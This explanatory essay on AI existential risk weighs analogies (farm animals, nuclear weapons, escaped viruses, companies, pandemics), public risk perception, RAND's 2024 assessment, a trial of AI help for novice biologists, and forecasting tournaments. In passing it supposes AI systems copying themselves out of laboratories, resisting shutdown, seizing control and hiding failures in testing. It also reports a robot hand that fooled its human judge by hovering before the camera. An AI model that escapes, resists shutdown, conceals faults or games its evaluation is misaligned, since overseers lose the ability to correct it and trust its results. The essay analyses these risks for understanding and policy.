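Farming requires a demand for something the weaker party provides, as well as a difference in power. An AI system does not eat meat. It might have a use for human labour, but only until machines could do the work more cheaply. In that case, working horses would be a better comparison, since people bred far fewer of them after tractors and cars replaced them. The farming analogy suggests that humans would be kept captive in large numbers, while the horse analogy suggests neglect or decline. Neither shows which is more likely.

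Developers also train AI systems to respect human interests, an influence hens have never had on farmers. As in the gorilla analogy, this difference matters to the extent that the training works.

Animal farming is more useful as a counterexample to Metzinger's view that better moral reasoning would make a superintelligence benevolent. Most humans can understand that a pig suffers, and many think cruelty is wrong, but they still buy products from intensive farms. Superior intelligence and some moral knowledge therefore do not guarantee good treatment of the weak. One clear case is enough to show this, whatever the other differences between farmers and machines.

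### Nuclear weapons

Comparisons with nuclear weapons usually start from competition between states. A country that believes its rivals will gain a decisive advantage has reason to hurry, and a mistake by one country can harm all the others. These features helped produce the nuclear arms race, and governments developing AI for military purposes face some of the same incentives. The analogy is fairly good as an argument about how states will behave.

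The nuclear analogy works less well as an argument about how to stay safe. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), point out that the threat of retaliation can deter a government from using a terrible weapon. The same threat might stop a government from attacking another with AI, but it cannot stop a government from losing control of an AI system by accident, since no leader would have chosen that outcome. A misaligned system might not fear retaliation either. Nuclear strategy offers no guidance about an agent with its own goals, because warheads have none.

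Critics object to the policies that the nuclear comparison encourages. The blog Making Science Public (2024) quotes one who writes that "nuke-inspired regulation won't prevent people from building powerful AIs" but will protect technology companies from competition. Controlling AI this way is difficult partly because model weights, unlike nuclear materials, are easy to copy.

Another analogy comes from the history of nuclear power. Russell told AFP that it may take a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" to make governments act, and he wants them to license AI as they license aviation and medicine. The comparison is about how governments behave. They often tighten rules after an accident, so it would hold even if AI failed in a completely different way from a reactor. It would not help if the first AI disaster were an existential one, because governments would have no chance to tighten the rules afterwards.

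### Escaped viruses

An AI system that copied itself out of a laboratory's computers would resemble a virus that leaked from a research institute, in that both could make more copies of themselves outside and would be hard to recall. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the comparison to argue that AI is less dangerous. Asked about an AI or a virus escaping and killing millions, he told Broad and Metz that it was "no contest" and that he worried about the virus.

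A virus does harm by copying itself, because each infected person can infect others. A copied AI system needs suitable hardware and electricity, and it does harm only if it then does something damaging. This supports Etzioni's view for now, but his comparison concerns present systems, and he also said that dangerous ones were very far away. The comparison does not show that a more capable system would remain less dangerous than a virus.

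The word "escape" also implies that the hazard is normally locked up. Laboratories do keep dangerous pathogens locked up, but AI companies release their systems to millions of customers and connect them to other software. Better containment would reduce the risk of a leak during development, but it would not help with a system that people had deliberately put in charge of something important.

### Companies

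A large company can design aircraft or run a worldwide delivery network, which no single person could do, and its pursuit of profit may conflict with the interests of the people around it. If superior capability and imperfect goals were enough to end human control, companies should have ended it already. Anyone who finds the second species argument convincing has to explain why companies haven't.

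One explanation is that people have ways of controlling agents more capable than themselves. Governments tax and regulate companies, courts fine them, and customers can go to a competitor. The same methods might work for AI. Users could compare how trustworthy rival systems are and switch away from any that cheated them.

The other explanation is that companies consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, warn the public, or leave. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it, along with his former employer OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. An AI system may have no part with a similar loyalty to humanity. A company also slows down when its staff go home, and it would stop if everyone died. This dependence on people has probably helped keep companies controllable, but AI could remove it, even within companies if it replaced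 enough of their staff. The analogy therefore shows that greater capability alone does not lead to domination, but it offers only limited reassurance about agents that could operate without people.

### How analogies affect policy

Aliens, animals and nuclear weapons are among the 55 analogies that Matthijs Maas collected in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023). He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. The list also includes a brain, a slave, a judge, electricity, a pollutant and a conjuring trick. Markets and bureaucracies are on it too, as older "intelligence technologies" that raise questions about how to keep an agent working for the people it is meant to serve.

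Maas argues that such comparisons influence which dangers reach the political agenda and which laws seem to fit. If AI is treated as a product, product-safety law is the obvious tool, but it can miss risks that arise during development. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, happened during an evaluation. Proposals for international bodies also involve comparisons. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests inspections of a dangerous material, whereas one modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, suggests shared research.

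Maas also considers whether researchers should publish AI systems that criminals could misuse. People who see AI as open science favour publication, and so do many who compare it to computer security, where revealing a flaw lets defenders repair it. Maas warns that this reasoning may not carry over to AI. A software company can send out a patch in days, but nobody can protect a vulnerable society from a new form of fraud that quickly. In Bartha's terms, fast repair connects publication with safety in the source case, computer security, but may be missing in the target, AI.

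It is harder to establish how much a metaphor changes people's minds. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which researchers described crime to some participants as a beast and to others as a virus. Participants who read about a beast were more likely to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about a virus put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. But a majority of the virus group still preferred policing.

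Maas maintains that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This is reasonable when a metaphor only directs attention. A regulator can think of AI as both a pollutant and a product if each comparison suggests something worth checking. But a person who concludes that humans will lose control to AI because gorillas lost control to humans is making an argument, which can be wrong.

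### Does AI only seem different because it is new?

Some sceptics think AI seems uniquely dangerous because of human psychology. From the 1970s onwards, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how new, deadly and voluntary they were. The researchers found that the ratings tended to vary together in two groups, which they called dread and the unknown. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. It scores high on the unknown if it seems new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both, while the public dreaded bicycles very little. Dread scores predicted especially well how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths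 more closely.

AI fits both descriptions. James K. Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in September 2026 that AI is "not understood and not under our perceived control, so it generates huge social concern". He compared AI to flying, which people think is more dangerous than driving because they fly less often, although flying is safer.

Extinction by AI does not rank near the top of people's fears, which suggests that novelty and lack of control do not fully explain what people fear. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in the UK to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, without suggesting any. An estimated 9% of adults named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. In a message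 test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the least effective AI theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while threats to jobs and children worked best.

Fear of AI's nearer effects is much more common. In Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, 51.9% feared that AI would harm the political process and 49.7% that it would hurt the economy, according to KPQ's *AI Just Cracked America's Top 10 Fears (My Local Ones Differ)* (2026). These fears put AI in the top ten for the first time, but this is not clear evidence of growing fear, since the Bangladeshi magazine Kishor Alo (2026) reports that the item about politics was new to the 2026 survey.

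The magazine also reports that 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, against 55% of those who never used it. Familiarity may reduce fear, but Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) notes that people who like technology may simply use it more. Differences by age also suggest that familiarity doesn't reduce fear. In a YouGov poll, 60% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and older, who are presumably less familiar with AI. YouGov also found that people express more concern about extinction when a question mentions a possible cause, so a survey's wording can create some of the worry it measures.

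If people would feel that AI was uniquely dangerous whether or not it was, their feeling is poor evidence that it is. But the argument that a capable system might pursue its own goals and defeat attempts to stop it does not rest on anyone's feelings, so even a complete psychological explanation of them would not refute it. A sceptic has to show that one of its premises is false. The psychology can also be used to argue against complacency. In *Divergent Reactions to Risk*, Friedman observes that campaigners on AI, like those on climate change, assume that voters would care more if they understood the danger, while critics of alarm about terrorism assume that voters would care less.

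Some experts share the public's sense that AI is poorly understood. RAND surveyed Americans about six hazards in *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its own researchers also assessed these hazards. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, they found the uncertainties about AI too large to say with any confidence how much its risk was changing.

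Hammitt's comparison with flying has a similar limit. A nervous passenger has no control over the plane, but the pilot does, and the safety record of flying shows that this arrangement works. With advanced AI, people dispute whether anyone would be in control, and there is no such record.

Critics also question the researchers' judgment and motives. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape there, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers "interpret all events in light of this story". Others suspect a financial motive, since investors may see a frightening technology as a valuable one. These are good reasons not to accept a warning just because of who gives it. They are also reasons to ask researchers, before results come in, which ones would lower their estimates of the danger.

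## How does AI risk compare with pandemics?

A pandemic is an epidemic that crosses many borders and usually infects a large number of people. Natural pandemics begin when a pathogen passes from animals to humans. An engineered pandemic would begin with a deliberately modified pathogen, which could be released in an attack or a laboratory accident. Historians can study many natural pandemics but no confirmed engineered one.

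Anyone who ranks AI risk above or below pandemic risk needs to specify whether they mean natural or engineered pandemics. Broad and Metz cite Ord for a one in 30 chance that a pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, but this is his estimate for engineered pandemics. He put the chance for natural pandemics at one in 10,000, more than 300 times lower.

| | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic | AI catastrophe |
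|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Contact with infected animals | A laboratory accident or an attack | Misalignment, misuse, or many smaller failures |
| **Spread** | From person to person | From person to person, perhaps after several releases | Through computer networks, copying, and people's decisions to use AI |
| **Adaptation** | Blind mutation | Design at first, then blind mutation | Updates by developers, and perhaps planning by the system |
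| **Warning signs** | Sick animals and small clusters of cases | Perhaps none before the first patients | Failures in testing and use, which a system might conceal |
| **Historical record** | Long and well studied | No confirmed case | No catastrophe, some smaller incidents |
| **Worst plausible outcome** | Billions of deaths, with extinction very unlikely | Billions of deaths, with extinction harder to rule out | Disputed, up to extinction or permanent loss of control |
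| **Who can prevent it** | Farmers, health services and governments | Laboratories, regulators and security services | AI developers, their customers and governments |
| **Recovery** | Immunity, vaccines and rebuilding | The same, unless attackers strike again | Possible only if people can regain control |

### Where engineered pathogens resemble AI

A disease spreads only while each infected person infects more than one other person on average. Suppose the average is three, so that one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. If vaccines, masks and distancing prevent 70% of those infections, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks, even if some infected people are never found. This is true of both natural and engineered pathogens. Partial measures might work much less well against a hostile AI system. If its operators deleted 70% of its copies, the rest could still do most of the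 damage, because the harm might depend on what a single copy can access.

People who modify a pathogen choose its starting properties but lose control of it after release, when further mutations and people's immune systems could make it more or less dangerous in ways nobody can yet predict. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which scientists tried to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between ferrets while staying as deadly. One altered virus did spread through droplets, but it killed none of the ferrets. This one result does not prove that easier spread always makes a virus less deadly, and Willis and colleagues expect scientists to overcome many of these obstacles within about 30 years.

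Developers can change an AI system after its release, but correcting the model is likely to require retraining, while a software company can often patch a single fault. Willis and colleagues warn that retraining may hide an error instead of removing it.

There is usually some warning before a natural pandemic. The World Health Organization's alert scale has six phases, from infections mostly in animals to widespread infection in people. An attacker could skip the early phases by releasing a pathogen directly among people. Unlike health officials facing a new virus, AI developers can test a system before release, but the results may be misleading. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball and had a person judge its success from a camera image. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp.

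The closest biological counterpart to losing control of AI may be an accident with an engineered pathogen. In both cases, competent people make something dangerous for a useful purpose, and they could decide not to make it. Researchers who alter viruses learn how influenza works, for instance, so stopping their work would have drawbacks too. One analysis found 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016, some of them deliberate, in which people were exposed to highly infectious agents. An influenza pandemic that killed about 700,000 people in 1977 may have come from a laboratory accident or a botched vaccine trial. The virus was probably an old natural strain, so the pandemic is evidence that research can start one, but not that an engineered pathogen would spread.

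Deliberate attacks are different because they require intent. States and some skilled individuals face fewer and fewer technical barriers to making a biological weapon, and Willis and colleagues think that a lack of intent may now be the most important limit on attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons, many people find them repellent, and terrorists may expect an attack to destroy their own cause. Like nuclear deterrence, these restraints do not prevent accidents, so bans on biological weapons are a better model for preventing the misuse of AI than for preventing misalignment.

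### RAND's 2024 assessment

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risks within a year and every ten years after that. The definitions in the U.S. Code list severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples of such threats. They don't mention AI, but they include threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". An engineered pandemic could fall under both pandemics and emerging technologies.

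The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. A permanent loss of control to AI would not be existential under US law if people survived, though it would be a global catastrophe if it seriously set back civilisation. The definition thus excludes the outcome for which the case against AI is arguably strongest.

The Department of Homeland Security asked a research centre run by RAND to do the first assessment. Willis and colleagues covered the five named hazards and used AI as the sixth. They described the consequences, likelihood and evidence for each:

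- **Consequences.** Pandemics mainly cause illness and death, followed by economic and social disruption. AI makes other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might disempower people.
- **Likelihood.** Human behaviour is making pandemics more likely, while science is improving people's ability to manage them. The likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI is deeply uncertain and depends on decisions about safety and use.
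- **Evidence.** There is strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. For AI, there is little evidence from experience and little rigorous modelling.

A risk is "deeply uncertain" when analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model of the problem to use, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. A forecaster who knows that a die has six sides is uncertain about the next roll, but not deeply uncertain. With AI, analysts also disagree about which outcomes are possible.

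Judging by the evidence entries, engineered pandemics are closer to AI than to natural pandemics. For natural pandemics, Willis and colleagues can cite the emergence of new infectious diseases, which became more than four times as frequent between 1940 and 2004. They expect natural pandemics to become two to four times as frequent by 2100, so that one like COVID-19 might occur every 25 to 50 years. They judge deliberate pandemics less likely than natural ones over the next decade, but think the two risks could become roughly equal later in the century. That judgement depends on guesses about future science and attackers' aims, just as AI forecasts depend on guesses about future systems.

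Willis and colleagues argue that AI is fundamentally different from the other five hazards because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". An asteroid hits the ground and a virus makes people ill, but they compare AI to petrol poured on a fire. However, a general who orders an attack on a distant city has no direct physical effect on it either, and most people would still say the general caused the destruction.

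They also found inadequate evidence that AI would lead to a global catastrophe within the 30 years they studied, and no compelling evidence that it could take control from people in that time. For longer periods, such as a century, they called the likelihood unknowable. Since they had found very little evidence of any kind, these conclusions are better read as a lack of proof than as a finding that the risk is low. Their assessment also dates from 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face. The law does not require another until the 2030s, an interval better suited to risks that change slowly, such as supervolcanoes, than to AI.

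#### Why AI appears twice

In one figure, Willis and colleagues place scenarios by how far their effects would reach and how good the evidence about them is. AI appears as two scenarios, "unaligned artificial general intelligence" and "AI's effects on existing risks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of intellectual tasks, though researchers disagree on the definition.

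AI could make existing risks worse without becoming superintelligent, for example by giving a military commander a false warning of a nuclear attack. Researchers can study that danger using present systems and existing knowledge of nuclear war. Whether and when general AI could threaten humanity was still in serious dispute, and Willis and colleagues thought such threats could be described only through scenarios. The same figure separates natural pandemics from intentional ones. A single score for "AI" or "pandemics" would hide the difference between the better-understood and more speculative risks within each category.

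#### Why recovery is "not applicable"

Willis and colleagues also list four ways to reduce each risk: making the event less likely, interrupting the process that leads to harm, making the effects less severe, and improving response and recovery. For pandemics, they make suggestions in all four categories, including vaccines against the most likely threats, safer laboratories, better public trust in health authorities, and faster development of treatments. For AI, they suggest building safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and retaining the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves. They leave the AI entry for making the effects less severe blank and mark the one for response and recovery "not applicable".

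Their reason is that AI could cause a catastrophe in so many undefined ways that reviewing how society might recover would be impractical, though they do not claim that recovery would be impossible. Emergency planners can stockpile antivirals because influenza will probably attack the lungs again, but they would not know what to stockpile against an unspecified action by an unspecified AI system.

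This reasoning works for unaligned AGI, but less well for AI's effects on existing risks. If AI helped cause a pandemic, people would need the same treatments as in any other pandemic. If it caused a nuclear war, they would need the food and medical supplies that Willis and colleagues recommend storing for nuclear war. Willis and colleagues also say that attacks on AI systems that run power grids could cause widespread blackouts, but utilities already know how to restart a grid. The table would have been more precise if it had marked recovery "not applicable" only for AGI and referred readers to the other five hazards for AI's effects on existing risks.

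#### Has a strategy followed?

Besides an assessment, the Act requires the department to add an annex to each federal emergency operations plan with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Each annex must explain how the strategy would work if several levels of critical infrastructure were destroyed or offline for a long time. That requirement would be useful after an AI-enabled attack on the grid, even if no one had planned for AI in particular. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex.

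It is unclear whether the department has added the annexes. FEMA's future is also uncertain. In the first days of his second term, President Trump called for the agency to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026), and Congress has considered bills to reform it. Even a complete set of annexes would be a strategy for helping survivors, and would do little to prevent an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. For prevention, Willis and colleagues recommended more research on all six hazards, but detailed plans only where the evidence was good enough. That evidence is much better for natural pandemics than for AI.

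### Would a pandemic leave more survivors?

People who rank AI above pandemics often say that a pathogen would leave survivors but a hostile AI would not. The claim about pathogens is well supported for natural pandemics. Rabies kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, the 1918 influenza reached almost every human community, and chickenpox can infect over 95% of a population, but no known pathogen does all three. A disease that kills very quickly also tends to make people too ill to go out and infect others.

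Past pandemics have killed huge numbers of people but fallen far short of causing extinction. Willis and colleagues calculate that a disease that infected a quarter of the world's eight billion people and killed a tenth of those infected would cause 200 million deaths. Their more extreme case is the first years of the Justinian plague, which began in 541 and reduced the population of affected areas by 20 to 25%. The same proportion of a future population of ten billion would be 2 to 2.5 billion people. They add that a repeat on that scale is less likely now because doctors can treat plague. The historical record is slightly biased, because no one could have recorded a pandemic that killed everyone, but the biological reasons for expecting survivors do not depend on that record.

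Engineered pandemics are harder to dismiss. An attacker might try to combine features that nature has kept apart, or release several pathogens at once, as in the RAND extinction study of 2025. But the pathogens would also have to reach everyone. Broad and Metz write that a single gallon of anthrax could end human life "if suitably distributed". Distribution would be most of the difficulty, because anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so someone would have to deliver the spores to everybody on Earth. A contagious pathogen would spread partly on its own, but would still miss isolated people unless attackers went looking for them.

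If attackers did go looking, as the fanatics imagined earlier might, the contrast with AI would largely disappear. Human attackers, unlike a machine, would still risk dying of their own disease. Natural pandemics and laboratory accidents involve no such attackers.

The second half of the claim, that a hostile AI would leave no survivors, is also doubtful, because a system could seize power without killing everyone. In 1970 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky joked that "if we're lucky," computers in control "might decide to keep us as pets." Other AI catastrophes would not involve a hostile system. If a faulty AI warning system led a government to start a nuclear war, the survivors would be in the same position as after any other nuclear war.

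A better comparison is what the survivors could do. After a very severe pandemic, they would still have farms, buildings, libraries and their own immunity, and nothing would be trying to stop them from rebuilding, but recovery would not be certain. In a study that Willis and colleagues cite, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that a tenth of biological wars that killed more than five billion people would eventually lead to extinction. That assumption implies that humanity would usually survive. People who had lost control to an AI system might be far more numerous and live much more comfortably, yet be unable to recover.

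### A pandemic made with AI's help

AI risk and pandemic risk can overlap, because someone could use AI to make a pathogen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for policymakers, lists the spread of biological weapons among the existing risks that AI makes worse. AI adds to this risk only if it supplies something the attacker lacks.

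Attackers may lack practical skill more than information. In a 2023 RAND study that Willis and colleagues describe, a language model gave advice about planning a biological attack but got important points wrong, including how to develop a weapon. Even with correct advice, an attacker would have to do the laboratory work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination. The attacker would also have to process, test and release the pathogen, and failure at any stage would probably stop the attack.

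In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for this lack of skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

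The participants attempted tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core series of tasks required them to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a type not known to cause disease. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but they had to work out the methods without instructions and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

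Only four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates was wide (0.24 to 2.62). The result was compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

There were signs that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.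 That range includes no effect, and because they designed this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Using the same model, they estimated that AI made success at the whole core sequence about 1.3 times as likely, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% without AI to just under 9% with it.

The benefit may have been small because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, although they gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

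The trial is good evidence that a model's high scores on biology tests do not mean it can turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about present danger, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. A later model that suggested the right DNA sequences would remove one of the obstacles they found, but it would not improve anyone's manual skill. They also tested unsupervised beginners, not trained biologists who needed help with one difficult step. Broad and Metz report that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had foiled several efforts by scientists whose research might have led to biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and it does not show that help from its models would have been decisive, but it suggests that the risk is not limited to novices.

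A virus designed with AI's help would still spread like any other, so those responding to the pandemic can classify it as a biological risk. For those trying to prevent it, it is also partly an AI risk, because AI companies could refuse dangerous requests and report suspicious customers, as suppliers of laboratory materials can.

### Is the virus the greater worry?

Etzioni called an escaped virus a greater worry than an escaped AI. He was comparing two things that might kill millions of people, and the record so far supports him. COVID-19 alone had caused about seven million recorded deaths by September 2023. No AI system has escaped from a laboratory and caused deaths on that scale, and Broad and Metz note that companies can shut off today's systems when they go wrong. Someone who wanted to save the most lives over the next few years would have good reason to start with pandemics.

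The best reply is that all this is true, but killing millions is not the same as ending humanity's future. A natural pandemic is far more likely than AI to kill millions, but very unlikely to kill everyone or stop the survivors from rebuilding. A highly capable AI system that resisted being shut off might do either. On this view, AI could cause fewer expected deaths than natural pandemics this decade and still be the larger existential risk. This reply depends on whether such a system is possible. Engineered pandemics could also still rival AI as an existential risk, because they might cause extinction and would not require any machine more capable than today's.

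Etzioni's choice between an AI and a virus also assumes the two are separate. Better laboratory security would reduce the chance of a leak no matter how the virus was made, and better disease surveillance would help detect an outbreak started by a rogue AI. But neither would help against a system that took control without using a pathogen.

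## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Analysts have three main ways to estimate how likely a disaster is. They can count how often it has happened, model the steps that would lead to it, or ask people who know the subject or forecast well. An insurer pricing fire policies can count past house fires. An engineer has to model whether a new bridge will stand, because that bridge has no history. A government wondering whether its neighbour will invade mostly has to ask people.

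Asteroid risk can be estimated by both counting and modelling. If a kilometre-wide body hits Earth once every half a million years, as Bostrom estimates, the chance of such a strike in any century is 1 in 5,000. Few of those strikes would kill everyone. Astronomers can also calculate the orbits of the large asteroids they have found, and physicists can model the effects of an impact.

The historical record of natural pandemics is messier. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams describes how teams of forecasters used it in 2022. They most often put the historical chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered this figure because of modern medicine. The median forecast was 3.63% among generalists with good forecasting records and 8.14% among specialists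 in biological risk. So even with centuries of data, judgement lowered the estimate by a factor of roughly three to six.

There are almost no past cases from which to estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic. No known biological attack has killed 100,000 people, so most of the forecasters started from a rate of zero. They disagreed about whether to count failed attacks and suspected laboratory leaks. Epidemiologists can model how a given pathogen would spread, but not whether someone will make and release it.

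Counting is even less useful for AI. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a projection from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear. There are models of how AI could cause a catastrophe, but their inputs are guesses. In practice, nearly every estimate for AI comes from asking people what they think the chance is.

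### Ord's figures and the 2022 tournament

Ord's 2020 estimates are the best known. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. These are one philosopher's judgements, and they cover unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead, made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population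 falling below 5,000.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, taken from Williams, Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts in each row specialize in that hazard.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
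| **AI** | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| **Engineered pathogens** | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| **Natural pathogens** | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| **Nuclear war** | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| **Any cause** | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

For natural hazards such as asteroids, the superforecasters gave 0.05% for a catastrophe and 0.0043% for extinction.

Both groups thought AI was the most likely of these hazards to cause extinction. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, so their ranking of the two depended on how many deaths the question specified. They also reversed Ord's ranking of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered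 pathogens to cause extinction.

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how lethal each group expected a catastrophe to be. For AI, the result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. For engineered pathogens, it is just over 1% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. Judging by these medians, the superforecasters seem to have thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than an engineered pandemic to kill nearly everyone, while the experts thought it somewhat less likely.

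These ratios can mislead, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different forecasters. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 4% and 40%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 2% respectively. The medians are 4% and 1%, a ratio of 25%, yet two of the three think a catastrophe has at most a 5% chance of leading to extinction. The 33% is also based on the answers of only seven biorisk experts to the final survey about pathogens. None of the figures includes a future in which everyone survives under the permanent control of an AI system.

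### How much are the forecasts worth?

The institute could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. This might mean that better forecasters worry less, but Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

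Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite payments for persuasive arguments. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a general tendency to expect disaster rather than from what people know about AI.

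Recruitment may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. The experts are therefore not a representative sample of people who work on these hazards.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that people who stated the chance of extinction as odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who stated it as a percentage. The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters and experts, who are more used to small probabilities. But the two groups' estimates for extinction by AI differ only by a factor of eight, and a much weaker wording effect would be enough to produce that difference.

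By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the participants' clearest error was underestimating AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk.

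Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will progress without underestimating how dangerous it is. A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. So even if they had expected such systems far too late, correcting that error would have left their median below the AI experts' original 3%.

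Scores on short-range forecasts are especially poor at exposing errors about rare events. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is 0.01% will nearly always score 0.0001, which is almost perfect, even though the forecast is too high by a factor of 100. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting contests a poor fit for this subject.

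### Newer estimates

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its standing panel of AI experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, assuming slow AI progress to 2030. Assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figure was 10%. For 2030 alone, the chances were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

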